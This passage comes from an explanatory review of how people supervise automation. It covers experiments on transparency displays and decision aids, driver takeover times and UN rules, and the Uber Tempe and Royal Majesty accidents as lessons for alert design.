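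For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid had given to each capability, which corresponds roughly to SAT Level 1. For the other half, it covered all three levels. A table showed which vehicle the aid rated higher on each capability, and bar graphs showed which conditions it had included and how much each had changed the score. If the aid had left out the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the graph showed the wrong number. A student could in principle find every error by comparing the graphs with the map. The researchers also put harmless errors into 10% of the correct recommendations, so that students could not simply reject any plan in which they found an error.

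The researchers reported effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to other factors. By the convention they used, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The fuller display increased the hit rate, the share of right advice that students accepted (0.34). It also increased d′, their ability to tell right advice from wrong (0.16), and their bias towards agreeing (0.18). Students made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and gave higher ratings for trust and usability. But the fuller display did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often.

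People can get better at telling right advice from wrong without catching more of the wrong advice. Suppose a student accepts 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice with the plain display, and 90% and 40% with the fuller one. The gap between the two acceptance rates widens, so d′ rises from 1.1 to 1.5. Over 100 missions, 25 of them with wrong advice, correct decisions rise from 75 to between 82 and 83. The student catches 15 of the aid's 25 errors with either display, so all of the improvement comes from accepting more of the right advice.

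In this example, c falls from −0.29 to −0.51, which means the student has become more willing to agree. If c had stayed the same while d′ rose, the student would have accepted 86% of the right advice and caught 17 errors. Because of the greater willingness to agree, the student catches two fewer errors but accepts about three more pieces of right advice. This is better overall if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but not if following wrong advice is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, as it often will be on a ship or in a hospital.

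The design of the display may partly explain why the students caught no more errors. Green borders marked the vehicle that the aid rated better, so students could quickly see support for good advice. When the aid left something out, the sign of the error was a missing symbol, which students could notice only by looking back at the map.

Operators' expectations probably matter too. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), participants knew before each block of trials how reliable the aid would be. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but not from the highly reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants may not have examined the details closely when they expected the aid to be right. If so, extra detail helps least in machines that rarely fail, because their operators have little reason to look at it. The result was worse in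 a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, where greater transparency made participants reject less of the wrong advice and reduced their sensitivity.

### Confidence labels

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. They were no faster or more accurate than the 64 students who saw no labels, and their ratings of workload, trust and usability did not differ.

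The students did use the labels, though. They were less willing to follow low-confidence advice, whether it was right or wrong, took longer over it, and reported more workload. The label had a large effect on their bias (0.47) and no detectable effect on d′. Because the two labels appeared equally often, the extra caution on some missions and the extra agreement on others roughly cancelled out. The researchers hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the graphs when an error was most likely, but the labels shifted the students' decisions in much the same way whether or not the graphs were there.

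The experiment also helps explain the conflicting results on confidence information. In McGuirl and Sarter's study of icing, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so the pilots who made it a rule to reject it were acting more sensibly than they might seem. In the 2024 experiment, low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, and the same rule would have done harm. The participants who benefited from Wiczorek and Manzey's graded alarm were also doing another task. They may have needed a quick signal of what to check, whereas the students could give each recommendation their full attention.

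### Reasons in a convoy

Wright and colleagues found that seeing a machine's reasons can help people catch its errors. In each of their two experiments, 60 people supervised a simulated military convoy of three vehicles, with 20 using each version of the display. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard. Over three missions it made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones using their map and a commander's messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Meanwhile, they watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation.

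One group saw only the agent's suggestion. A second also saw the reason for it, such as a potential roadside bomb, and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report behind it. The reason and the age of the report both belong to SAT Level 2, so the experiments did not test the effect of showing predicted outcomes.

In Experiment 1, the map showed hazards on the planned route but not on the detour. In Experiment 2, it showed hazards on both, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer, listing each hazard and the weight the agent had given it. The table shows the average results per person.

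| Experiment and display | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| 1: with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| 1: with reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| 2: suggestion only | 1.00 | about 3.8 | 13.2 |
| 2: with reason | 0.90 | about 3.8 | 13.3 |
| 2: with reason and age of report | 1.50 | about 3.1 | 13.4 |

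(The approximate figures are what remains after subtracting the correct decisions and the wrong acceptances from 18.)

Without reasons, participants in Experiment 1 accepted about half of the wrong suggestions, no better than chance. Showing a reason cut this to about a fifth, and adding the age of the report raised it to 44%. Both differences were statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose with a reason and fell when the age was added, but the rise just missed the usual threshold for significance and the fall was well short of it.

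Estimated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.4 without a reason, 2.2 with one and 1.7 with the age added. These figures are rough, since each person saw only six wrong suggestions, but they point to a real improvement in telling right advice from wrong, which in this case did lead people to catch more errors. The reason probably helped because it made the suggestion easy to check. A participant who read that the detour was due to a potential bomb could look for the commander's message about that bomb, whereas the students in the vehicle experiment had to compare several graphs with a map.

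Wright and colleagues argue that the age of a report undid this because it was ambiguous. A bomb reported six hours ago may still be there or may be gone, and nothing in the message helped participants judge which, so they may have left the decision to the agent. The researchers had expected the extra detail to cause information overload, but participants who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. These workload ratings give little support to the overload explanation. They fit better with participants having stopped examining the suggestions closely, although the experiment did not measure ambiguity directly.

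### More information about the task

In Experiment 2, giving reasons made no significant difference to how many of the agent's wrong suggestions people accepted. Even the group without reasons accepted only one in six. The main cause was probably the map, which showed hazards on both routes, so participants could compare the routes for themselves and depended less on the agent's explanation. In Experiment 1, participants knew only that the detour was supposed to be at least as safe as the planned route, so accepting a needless detour must have seemed harmless.

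Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the task can offset some of the harm done by ambiguous reasoning. The extra information reduced wrong acceptances, but participants also rejected far more good advice. Participants given no reasons turned down about 3.8 of the 12 right suggestions in Experiment 2, compared with 0.85 in Experiment 1. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4 in both experiments, while their response bias (c) went from about −0.8 to 0.2. The fuller map in Experiment 2 seems to have made people more sceptical of the agent without making them better at spotting its errors. They also made fewer correct decisions overall.

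The comparison needs some caution because different people took part in the two experiments. For the groups who saw reasons, both the map and the length of the messages changed. The comparison is cleaner for the groups without reasons, since the agent gave them no explanation in either experiment.

The benefit of a display also depends on who uses it. In Experiment 1, people who were good at mentally rotating objects chose better routes than others only when they had a reason and did not also see the age of the report. In Experiment 2, people with less working memory accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation chose worse routes, whereas Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that high scorers detected more of an automated system's failures.

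### Accuracy, workload, speed and awareness

Bhaskara's 2017 review covered the few experiments that had compared levels of transparency by then. Operators generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but in some experiments further information made them perform worse. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, later reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) indicate that greater transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation, without slowing people down or adding to their workload.

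Accuracy can improve entirely because people accept more good advice, as it did for the students. This is useful if operators ignore a machine that gives good advice, but it does not help them catch the machine's errors.

More information did not seem to add much to workload in these experiments. Bhaskara found no effect on workload or response time. In the convoy experiment with the simpler map, neither overall workload nor decision time differed significantly between the displays. The students found the task easier with the fuller display, perhaps because it did some of the arithmetic for them. But all of these experiments gave people time to read, and RoboLeader's simulation paused while the participant decided. The 2024 paper, citing a study of ship navigation by van de Merwe and colleagues, warns against assuming that transparency will help when time is critical.

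There is less evidence on SA. Bhaskara found only one study that had measured it, by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016). In that study, SA improved when the agent showed its reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed its uncertainty. The 2024 experiment did not measure SA.

Wright and colleagues measured situation awareness by questioning participants during the missions. In Experiment 1, participants who saw the age of the report scored significantly higher on perceiving their surroundings than those who saw only the reason. Scores for predicting what would happen to the convoy also tended to rise with each addition to the message, but comprehension scores did not differ significantly. Yet the group who saw the age accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues think the participants who saw the age may have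 watched the surroundings more closely because they were neglecting the choice of route.

If so, SA scores can go up because the operator has stopped supervising the machine. The perception questions were about people and objects around the convoy, so an operator could answer them without knowing whether RoboLeader was right. A test of SA for supervisors should also cover the machine, with questions about, for example, which report a suggestion depends on and whether that report is still valid.

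Trust ratings can be misleading too. In Experiment 1, the participants who accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also gave the agent the lowest average ratings for trust and usability. An agent that is wrong a third of the time arguably deserves less trust, so the lower ratings may reflect better calibration. A designer who chose a display by these ratings would have rejected the one people used when they made the best decisions.

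Most of this evidence comes from novices who accept or reject one recommendation at a time. Studies with experts in nuclear control rooms, automated driving and ship navigation have generally supported transparency too. But experts often supervise a machine that acts continuously, and have to decide when to intervene. In a whole plant, a new display can also change who does which job and how the team works together, which may affect performance in unexpected ways.

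### Finding the smallest sufficient display

Engineers can also treat the choice of what to display as a mathematical problem. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (2020), Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues look for the smallest set of measurements from which a user can work out everything the task requires. They call this sensor selection because they treat each measurement that could be displayed as a sensor.

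A simple example is a robot that moves along a straight line with a camera on top. Its state consists of its position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. The user's task is to keep the velocity above a minimum. A user who watches the position change can work out the velocity, and then the acceleration from changes in the velocity. The position alone therefore gives the user three of the four quantities.

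Vinod and colleagues write Γ(S) for the number of independent quantities that a user can reconstruct from a set of measurements S. A display is sufficient for the task if

Γ(S) = Γ(S together with the measurements that define the task).

In other words, adding the velocity to the display would tell the user nothing new.

| Display | Γ | Γ with velocity added | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 3 | Yes |
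| Velocity | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Position and camera heading | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The acceleration is not enough because it shows only how the velocity is changing. Without knowing the starting velocity, a user can't tell how fast the robot is moving. The camera heading is unrelated to the robot's motion.

The model also accounts for trust by requiring Γ(S) to be at least k, where a higher k means less trust in the automation. The idea is that a user who trusts the machine more will accept seeing less of its state. In the robot example, position or velocity is enough when k is 1 or 2. The display must show position when k is 3, and both position and camera heading when k is 4.

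Vinod and colleagues applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators, where the operator must maintain the flow of power to one substation. In normal operation, a trusting operator needs measurements from the 17 generators that matter directly to the task. An operator with moderate trust needs 22, and one with no trust needs all 54. When every second generator is out of service, these numbers fall to 15, 17 and 28. The remaining measurements then carry more information about the rest of the network, so the smallest display can leave out two generators that the task depends on. A designer would be unlikely to find this display by intuition, and even the efficient search for it took about 27 hours of computing.

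The method is useful for checking whether a display leaves out something essential. But a display is sufficient in this sense if an ideal user could work out the answer from it, and the model assumes that the user can calculate rates of change and combine them correctly. With level wings, for example, an aircraft's angle of attack is roughly the angle of its nose minus the angle of its flight path, so a pilot can estimate it without an instrument that shows it. The crew of Air France 447 were in no position to do this sort of calculation. The smallest sufficient display leaves out measurements that users could derive, so it may give them more mental work.

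It also assumes that the automation works correctly and that the engineers know exactly how the system behaves. Those assumptions fail in the situations where supervision matters most. If the robot's position sensor freezes, a user who sees only the position will conclude that the robot has stopped. A separate velocity reading would be redundant in the model, but it would let the user discover the fault.

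The treatment of trust is also questionable. Vinod and colleagues concentrate on users who trust the machine too little, and say that it may be possible to extend the model to overtrust. As it stands, the model allots the least information to the people who trust the machine most, including those whose trust is unjustified, who most need to see evidence of the machine's limits.

Finally, Γ never falls when a designer adds a measurement. Vinod and colleagues keep displays small because too much information can overwhelm a user, but the formula counts every item as an equal burden. It cannot represent the result in Wright's first experiment, where a few extra words about the age of a report made decisions worse. It also omits the layout of the display, the time available to read it and the competition between messages. The researchers tested their algorithms on a simulated grid and did not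 ask anyone to use the resulting displays.

### Alarm floods

Messages compete most for the operator's attention in an alarm flood, when one fault sets off alarms throughout a plant. If a pump stops, the flow drops, a tank overheats and the pressure rises, and each of these changes may have its own alarm. All the alarms can be accurate, but most of them report effects of the same fault, and the operator has to find the cause among them.

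At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control panel did not directly show the valve's position. It had a light indicating that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

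The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, now use limits on alarm rates. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an acceptable long-term average for one operator is about one alarm every ten minutes, and the most an operator can manage is about two in that time. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and the alarms at Three Mile Island came at no less than ten times that rate.

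An average can hide a flood. A plant that produces 100 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day averages about 0.7 every ten minutes, which is within the limit, so engineers need to count floods separately. The limits also don't specify which alarms to remove. Software can suppress the low-flow alarm when the pump has stopped, because the operator already knows about the pump. But a rule like this can remove an alarm the operator needs, as the A330's 60-knot cut-off did.

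## When the information arrives

An accurate, well-chosen message can still fail if it arrives at the wrong time. A warning may leave too little time to respond, and any message may break the operator's concentration at a bad moment. An operator who reads the machine's advice before studying the problem may never form their own view. Researchers have studied warnings most closely in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and then hand control back to the driver.

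### Handing back control

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by levels, which are unrelated to the levels of SA. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or play a game but must take over when the car signals. The time budget is the time between this signal and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation.

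Suppose a driver is playing a game on a phone when a chime sounds because roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, understand the traffic, decide what to do, and then steer or brake. These stages overlap. The driver can put down the phone and grip the wheel while still working out where the other cars are.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention. The studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows what changed takeover time when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

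| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request given instead of none | −0.58 s |

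(The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.)

The size of some of these effects is uncertain. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies, holding a device added only about 0.56 seconds, less than half the figure in the table. But holding a device slowed drivers down in both analyses.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of danger, and some studies found that drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal and would prefer sensors that detect trouble further ahead.

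The mean of 2.72 seconds is also a poor basis for setting a time budget. Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, including those who never respond, and studies usually left non-responders out of their averages. Most studies tested each person several times, although a real driver may go months before a first takeover. Nearly all took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, according to EE World, a trade publication.

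### Hands on the wheel before understanding

Takeover time ends when the driver acts, whether or not they understand the traffic. To find out how long understanding takes, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway. Each person watched 24 videos lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, with four or six other cars on the road. After each video, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

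Participants placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The next table compares these results with those of a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues cite. The distances assume the speed in the videos, 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h).

| Time | What the driver has done or can do | Distance travelled |
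|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Look away from the other task | 14 m |
| 1.5 s | Put hands on the wheel | 42 m |
| 3 s | Check the mirrors | 84 m |
| 7–12 s | Reproduce the positions of nearby cars | 196–336 m |
| 20 s or more | Judge their relative speeds | 560 m or more |

By this comparison, a driver can be holding the wheel five seconds or more before having a good picture of the traffic. The gap could be wider in practice, because the people watching videos did not have to stop playing a game first. It could also be narrower, because drawing a plan of six cars is harder than seeing that the next lane is empty. The other cars in the videos were also at most 2.5 metres per second faster or slower than the viewer's own, which is hard to see, whereas a driver would notice a lorry stopped ahead much sooner.

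Studies of driving give broadly similar times. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Samuel and colleagues in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. In another, by Mok and colleagues, few drivers given 2 seconds' notice got through a hazard safely, while those given 5 or 8 seconds did much better. Other work suggests that drivers may take 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully steady control of the car.

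More notice improves drivers' situation awareness only up to a point. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, had 30 people play a phone game while a video showed their car approaching a motorway exit. Between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit, they heard a spoken request to take over. They pressed a key when they felt ready, the video stopped, and they answered twelve SAGAT-style questions.

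The average score was between 57% and 69% with 6 to 14 seconds' notice, peaked at 84% with 16 seconds, and fell back to 67% with 60 seconds. Participants with 60 seconds' notice still noticed things such as turn signals, scoring 80% on perception, but they scored only 56% on comprehension, the lowest for any warning time.

Tan and Zhang nonetheless recommend 16 to 60 seconds of notice. Their statistical model adjusts for how far from the exit people took over, and people who waited longer to take over knew more. The adjusted result for a minute's notice describes someone who takes over at the same distance from the exit as everyone else. Drivers who get a minute's notice and take over at once may gain little from it. The analysis also leaves out 35 trials in which people missed the exit, so the scores describe only those who took over in time.

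### Rules for handovers

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets international rules for automated lane keeping, which lets a driver stop watching the road. It calls the takeover request a transition demand. The car must keep driving while it waits for a response, and within 4 seconds it must make the demand more insistent. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop in its lane. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began, though a severe fault can justify starting the manoeuvre sooner. For foreseeable events, such as the end of a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them if the driver doesn't respond.

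Ten seconds is within the range that Lu and colleagues found for learning the positions of other cars, but well short of Tan and Zhang's 16 seconds. The rule is safer than this comparison implies, because the car will stop itself if the driver does nothing. The greater risk may be that a driver responds too soon. During a transition demand, the system may switch off once the driver has taken the wheel and the system has confirmed that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. That check covers the first 3 seconds of the table above, but no sensor in the car checks whether the driver has understood the traffic.

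On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The framework doesn't cover assisted systems, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Manufacturers will have to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and will have to monitor how they perform on the road. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the automation must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Shortly before the vote, the drafters also changed the requirements for fallback, or what happens when the automation can't continue, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

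These rules make the vehicle's safety depend less on how quickly a person can take over, but the timing of warnings remains just as important for cars that still need a driver's supervision. Reports conflict on when the rules take effect. WAM reported roughly one month, while the secretary of the working party behind the rules told AFP that he expected January 2027.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel of the vehicle, a Volvo, to supervise Uber's experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

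| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object. The system predicts that it will stay still. |
| 4.2 | 45 | The system classifies the object as a vehicle, still stationary. |
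| 3.9 | 45 | It predicts that the vehicle will continue along the next lane. |
| 3.8–2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies the object as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 | The object becomes unknown again, now partly in the car's path. The system plans to steer around it. |
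| 1.2 | 43 | The system recognises a bicycle fully in its path and an emergency. It holds back braking for one second. |
| About 1.0 | 43 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | 41 | An alert sounds as the system begins a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the wheel. |
| 0 | 39 | Impact. |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so the software treated her as stationary after each change. When a classification lasted long enough to build a track, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

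Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. A false alert would have done far less harm than needless hard braking, so the fear of false alarms is a much weaker reason to withhold an alert than to delay braking.

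Even so, an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for most drivers. If the operator had needed 2.72 seconds, the average Zhang and colleagues found, an alert at the first detection would have left about 53 metres to brake, enough for an ordinary stop. An alert at 3.9 seconds would have left about 20 metres, too little to stop in, although hard braking could have cut the speed to around 15 mph. At both moments, however, the software had classified the object only as a vehicle outside the car's path, and an alert for every such object would have sounded constantly in city traffic.

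The operator had shown she could respond to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system signalled that it was disengaging and she took control 3 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact, and named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to oversee its operators and to guard against people's attention drifting when they supervise automation.

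The Volvo's own safety system might have prevented the crash without the driver's help. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes were not designed to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average takeover time, and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a test with a crash dummy, the standard car also avoided the impact or greatly reduced its speed.

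Uber later kept the Volvo system active, made its own software retain an object's earlier positions, and phased out the delay. These changes helped because they let the car act in the last two seconds, when a distracted person can do very little.

### When to interrupt

An early alert also has a drawback, since it usually interrupts the operator in another task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a computer task whose steps had to follow a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. A navigator who glances at a trivial message while working through a checklist could skip a step in the same way, even if reading the message takes only a moment.

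Software can interrupt at once, let the person choose when to look, wait for a moment when the workload seems low, or save messages for fixed times. Daniel McFarlane compared these four methods in a 2002 experiment in which people played a game while a second task kept arriving. People generally did well when they could choose when to look, but they tended to put off the second task, so this method is unsuitable where even a short delay matters.

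A designer can work out how long a message may wait by counting back from the event. If a ferry will come too close in ten minutes, and the navigator needs two minutes to understand the situation and one to turn the ship, the message can wait up to seven minutes. It could appear quietly at first and sound an alarm only if the navigator hasn't opened it by then. A takeover request with eight seconds' notice leaves no time for this, so it has to interrupt at once.

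The designer also needs a margin for error, because if the estimate of the ferry's speed is poor, waiting for a convenient moment may use up time that the navigator turns out to need. An AI agent that stops to ask permission also interrupts its user, but unlike a car at 100 km/h, it can often wait for an answer.

### Advice before or after a judgement

An operator with minutes to spare can work out an answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. This could prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also gives the operator a reason to look harder when the two answers differ.

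Suppose an operator makes 100 choices between two options. The machine is right 75% of the time, the operator working alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 40 times, and the operator will be right in 17 or 18 of those cases. By checking only the disagreements, the operator could catch about 70% of the machine's 25 errors. The rest would go unnoticed because both made the same mistake. In practice the operator would miss more, since people and machines tend to err on the same hard cases.

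Deciding first does not help without the check. An operator who kept their own answer in every disagreement would be right 70% of the time, less often than one who accepted all the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an influential early test in which 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think first: they decided before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer, they had to ask to see it, or they had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw a recommendation and explanation immediately.

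Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Low ratings also accompanied better decisions in Wright's first convoy experiment. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, so a prompt to think might be less effective for the people who need it most. The main result pools the three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

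Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the timing of advice more directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In two experiments, participants judged whether defendants were guilty. They received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when it came first.

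The results were less encouraging for experienced professionals. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in response bias (c) than an improvement in sensitivity (d′). When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion, a check that could have helped resolve the disagreement. They may have wanted to defend the answer they had already given.

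Recording a provisional answer did not make the radiologists take longer. They had to examine the X-ray anyway, so the method changed the order of their work without adding much to it. It would add more work in a job where people now accept most advice after a glance, because they would have to start forming their own judgement first. That extra work is the purpose of the method, but it also uses up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

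Deciding first therefore seems most worthwhile when wrong advice does serious harm, the operator has a real chance of spotting the error, and a disagreement leads to a further check. It makes no sense for a stall warning or an urgent takeover request, which leave no time for it.

### Explaining before and after the task

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher who studies how people delegate work to machines, applies similar reasoning to explanations. In *Trust, Transparency, Explanation, and Planning* (2021), he argues that explaining an action while it is under way uses the attention that automation was meant to save. People hand over a task so that they can attend to something else. If they have to follow the machine's reasoning at every step, they are redoing much of the task and reading explanations as well.

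The longest ferry message in the table of SAT levels, for example, has 56 words and takes about 14 seconds to read. A navigator could manage one of these during a watch, but someone supervising five machines that each sent such a message every minute would have 70 seconds of reading to do per minute.

Miller's remedy is to move much of the explanation to the planning before a task and the debriefing after it, when people have time to ask questions. Suppose, for example, that an operator is sending a reconnaissance drone to photograph a bridge.

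| Time | What the operator and the drone's software exchange |
|---|---|
| One hour before take-off | The software proposes a route and explains that a shorter one passes too close to a radar. They agree on a second route in case of bad weather, and on what the drone should do if it loses radio contact. |
| During the flight | The drone reports "second route, weather". |
| After landing | The software shows when the forecast proved wrong and why it changed route at that point. The operator asks for an earlier change next time. |

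The three words sent during the flight are enough because the operator already knows what the second route is and why the drone would take it. Without the planning, the same message would leave the operator with several questions mid-flight, when they are hardest to deal with. The debriefing comes too late to help with that flight, but it can correct the operator's trust in the drone before the next one.

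Research on human teams supports part of this argument. In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to adapt to stress by relying less on explicit requests. Members learned to anticipate what information a colleague needed, based on what they knew of one another's tasks, and to pass it on without being asked. After the training, the teams performed better than before and better than a control group.

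This shows that preparation can reduce the need to talk when people are busy. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the naval officers could notice that a colleague was struggling and change what they said, while the drone's three words would be the same whether or not the operator had remembered the plan. The preparation also did not replace communication during the task. In one version of the training, leaders also learned to give the team short, regular updates on the situation.

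Miller's remedy faces a harder test when events depart from the plan, as they did in the Tempe crash. Uber had planned thoroughly in some respects. It had mapped the route in advance, its vehicles had driven it about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Her training had covered pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. From this preparation she could have known what to look out for, but not that someone was crossing the road that night.

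For events like this, the plan has to include a rule for when the machine should alert the operator. The software in Tempe recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a rule that waited for emergencies would have failed. But by then it had been reclassifying the object for about four seconds. Uber could have decided in advance that the car would slow down and alert the operator whenever the software kept reclassifying an object near the car's path. Slowing down would have gained time even if the operator had still been looking at her phone.

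Engineers would have to test how often such a rule would slow the car unnecessarily, perhaps on recordings from earlier drives. They would also have to think of the rule before it was needed. A drone can report "second route, weather" because someone foresaw bad weather. The operator has no agreed phrase for an unforeseen problem and may need a full explanation during the flight.

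## Why operators miss information that is on the display

On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, a message appeared early in the voyage, stayed on the screen for more than a day, and had no effect. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which came loose about an hour after departure. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading alone. This method did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour.

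The ship's satellite receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. It then displayed SOL, which meant it had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. About 33 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. (Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low, and the NTSB's "more than 34 hours" matches the time since departure.) The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

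The letters SOL and DR were very small, and the GPS receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The installer had not connected it to an external alarm. But the officers used its coordinates to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, so they must have read numbers about 30 times from a screen that also showed SOL and DR.

The ship had several other means of revealing the error.

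| Check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate. Both now came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed. |
| Hourly positions on the chart | The officers took them from the GPS receiver. |
| Map on the radar screen | It showed the ship at the GPS position, which stayed close to the planned track. |
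| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It gave the right position at the grounding, but the officers did not systematically compare it with the GPS. |
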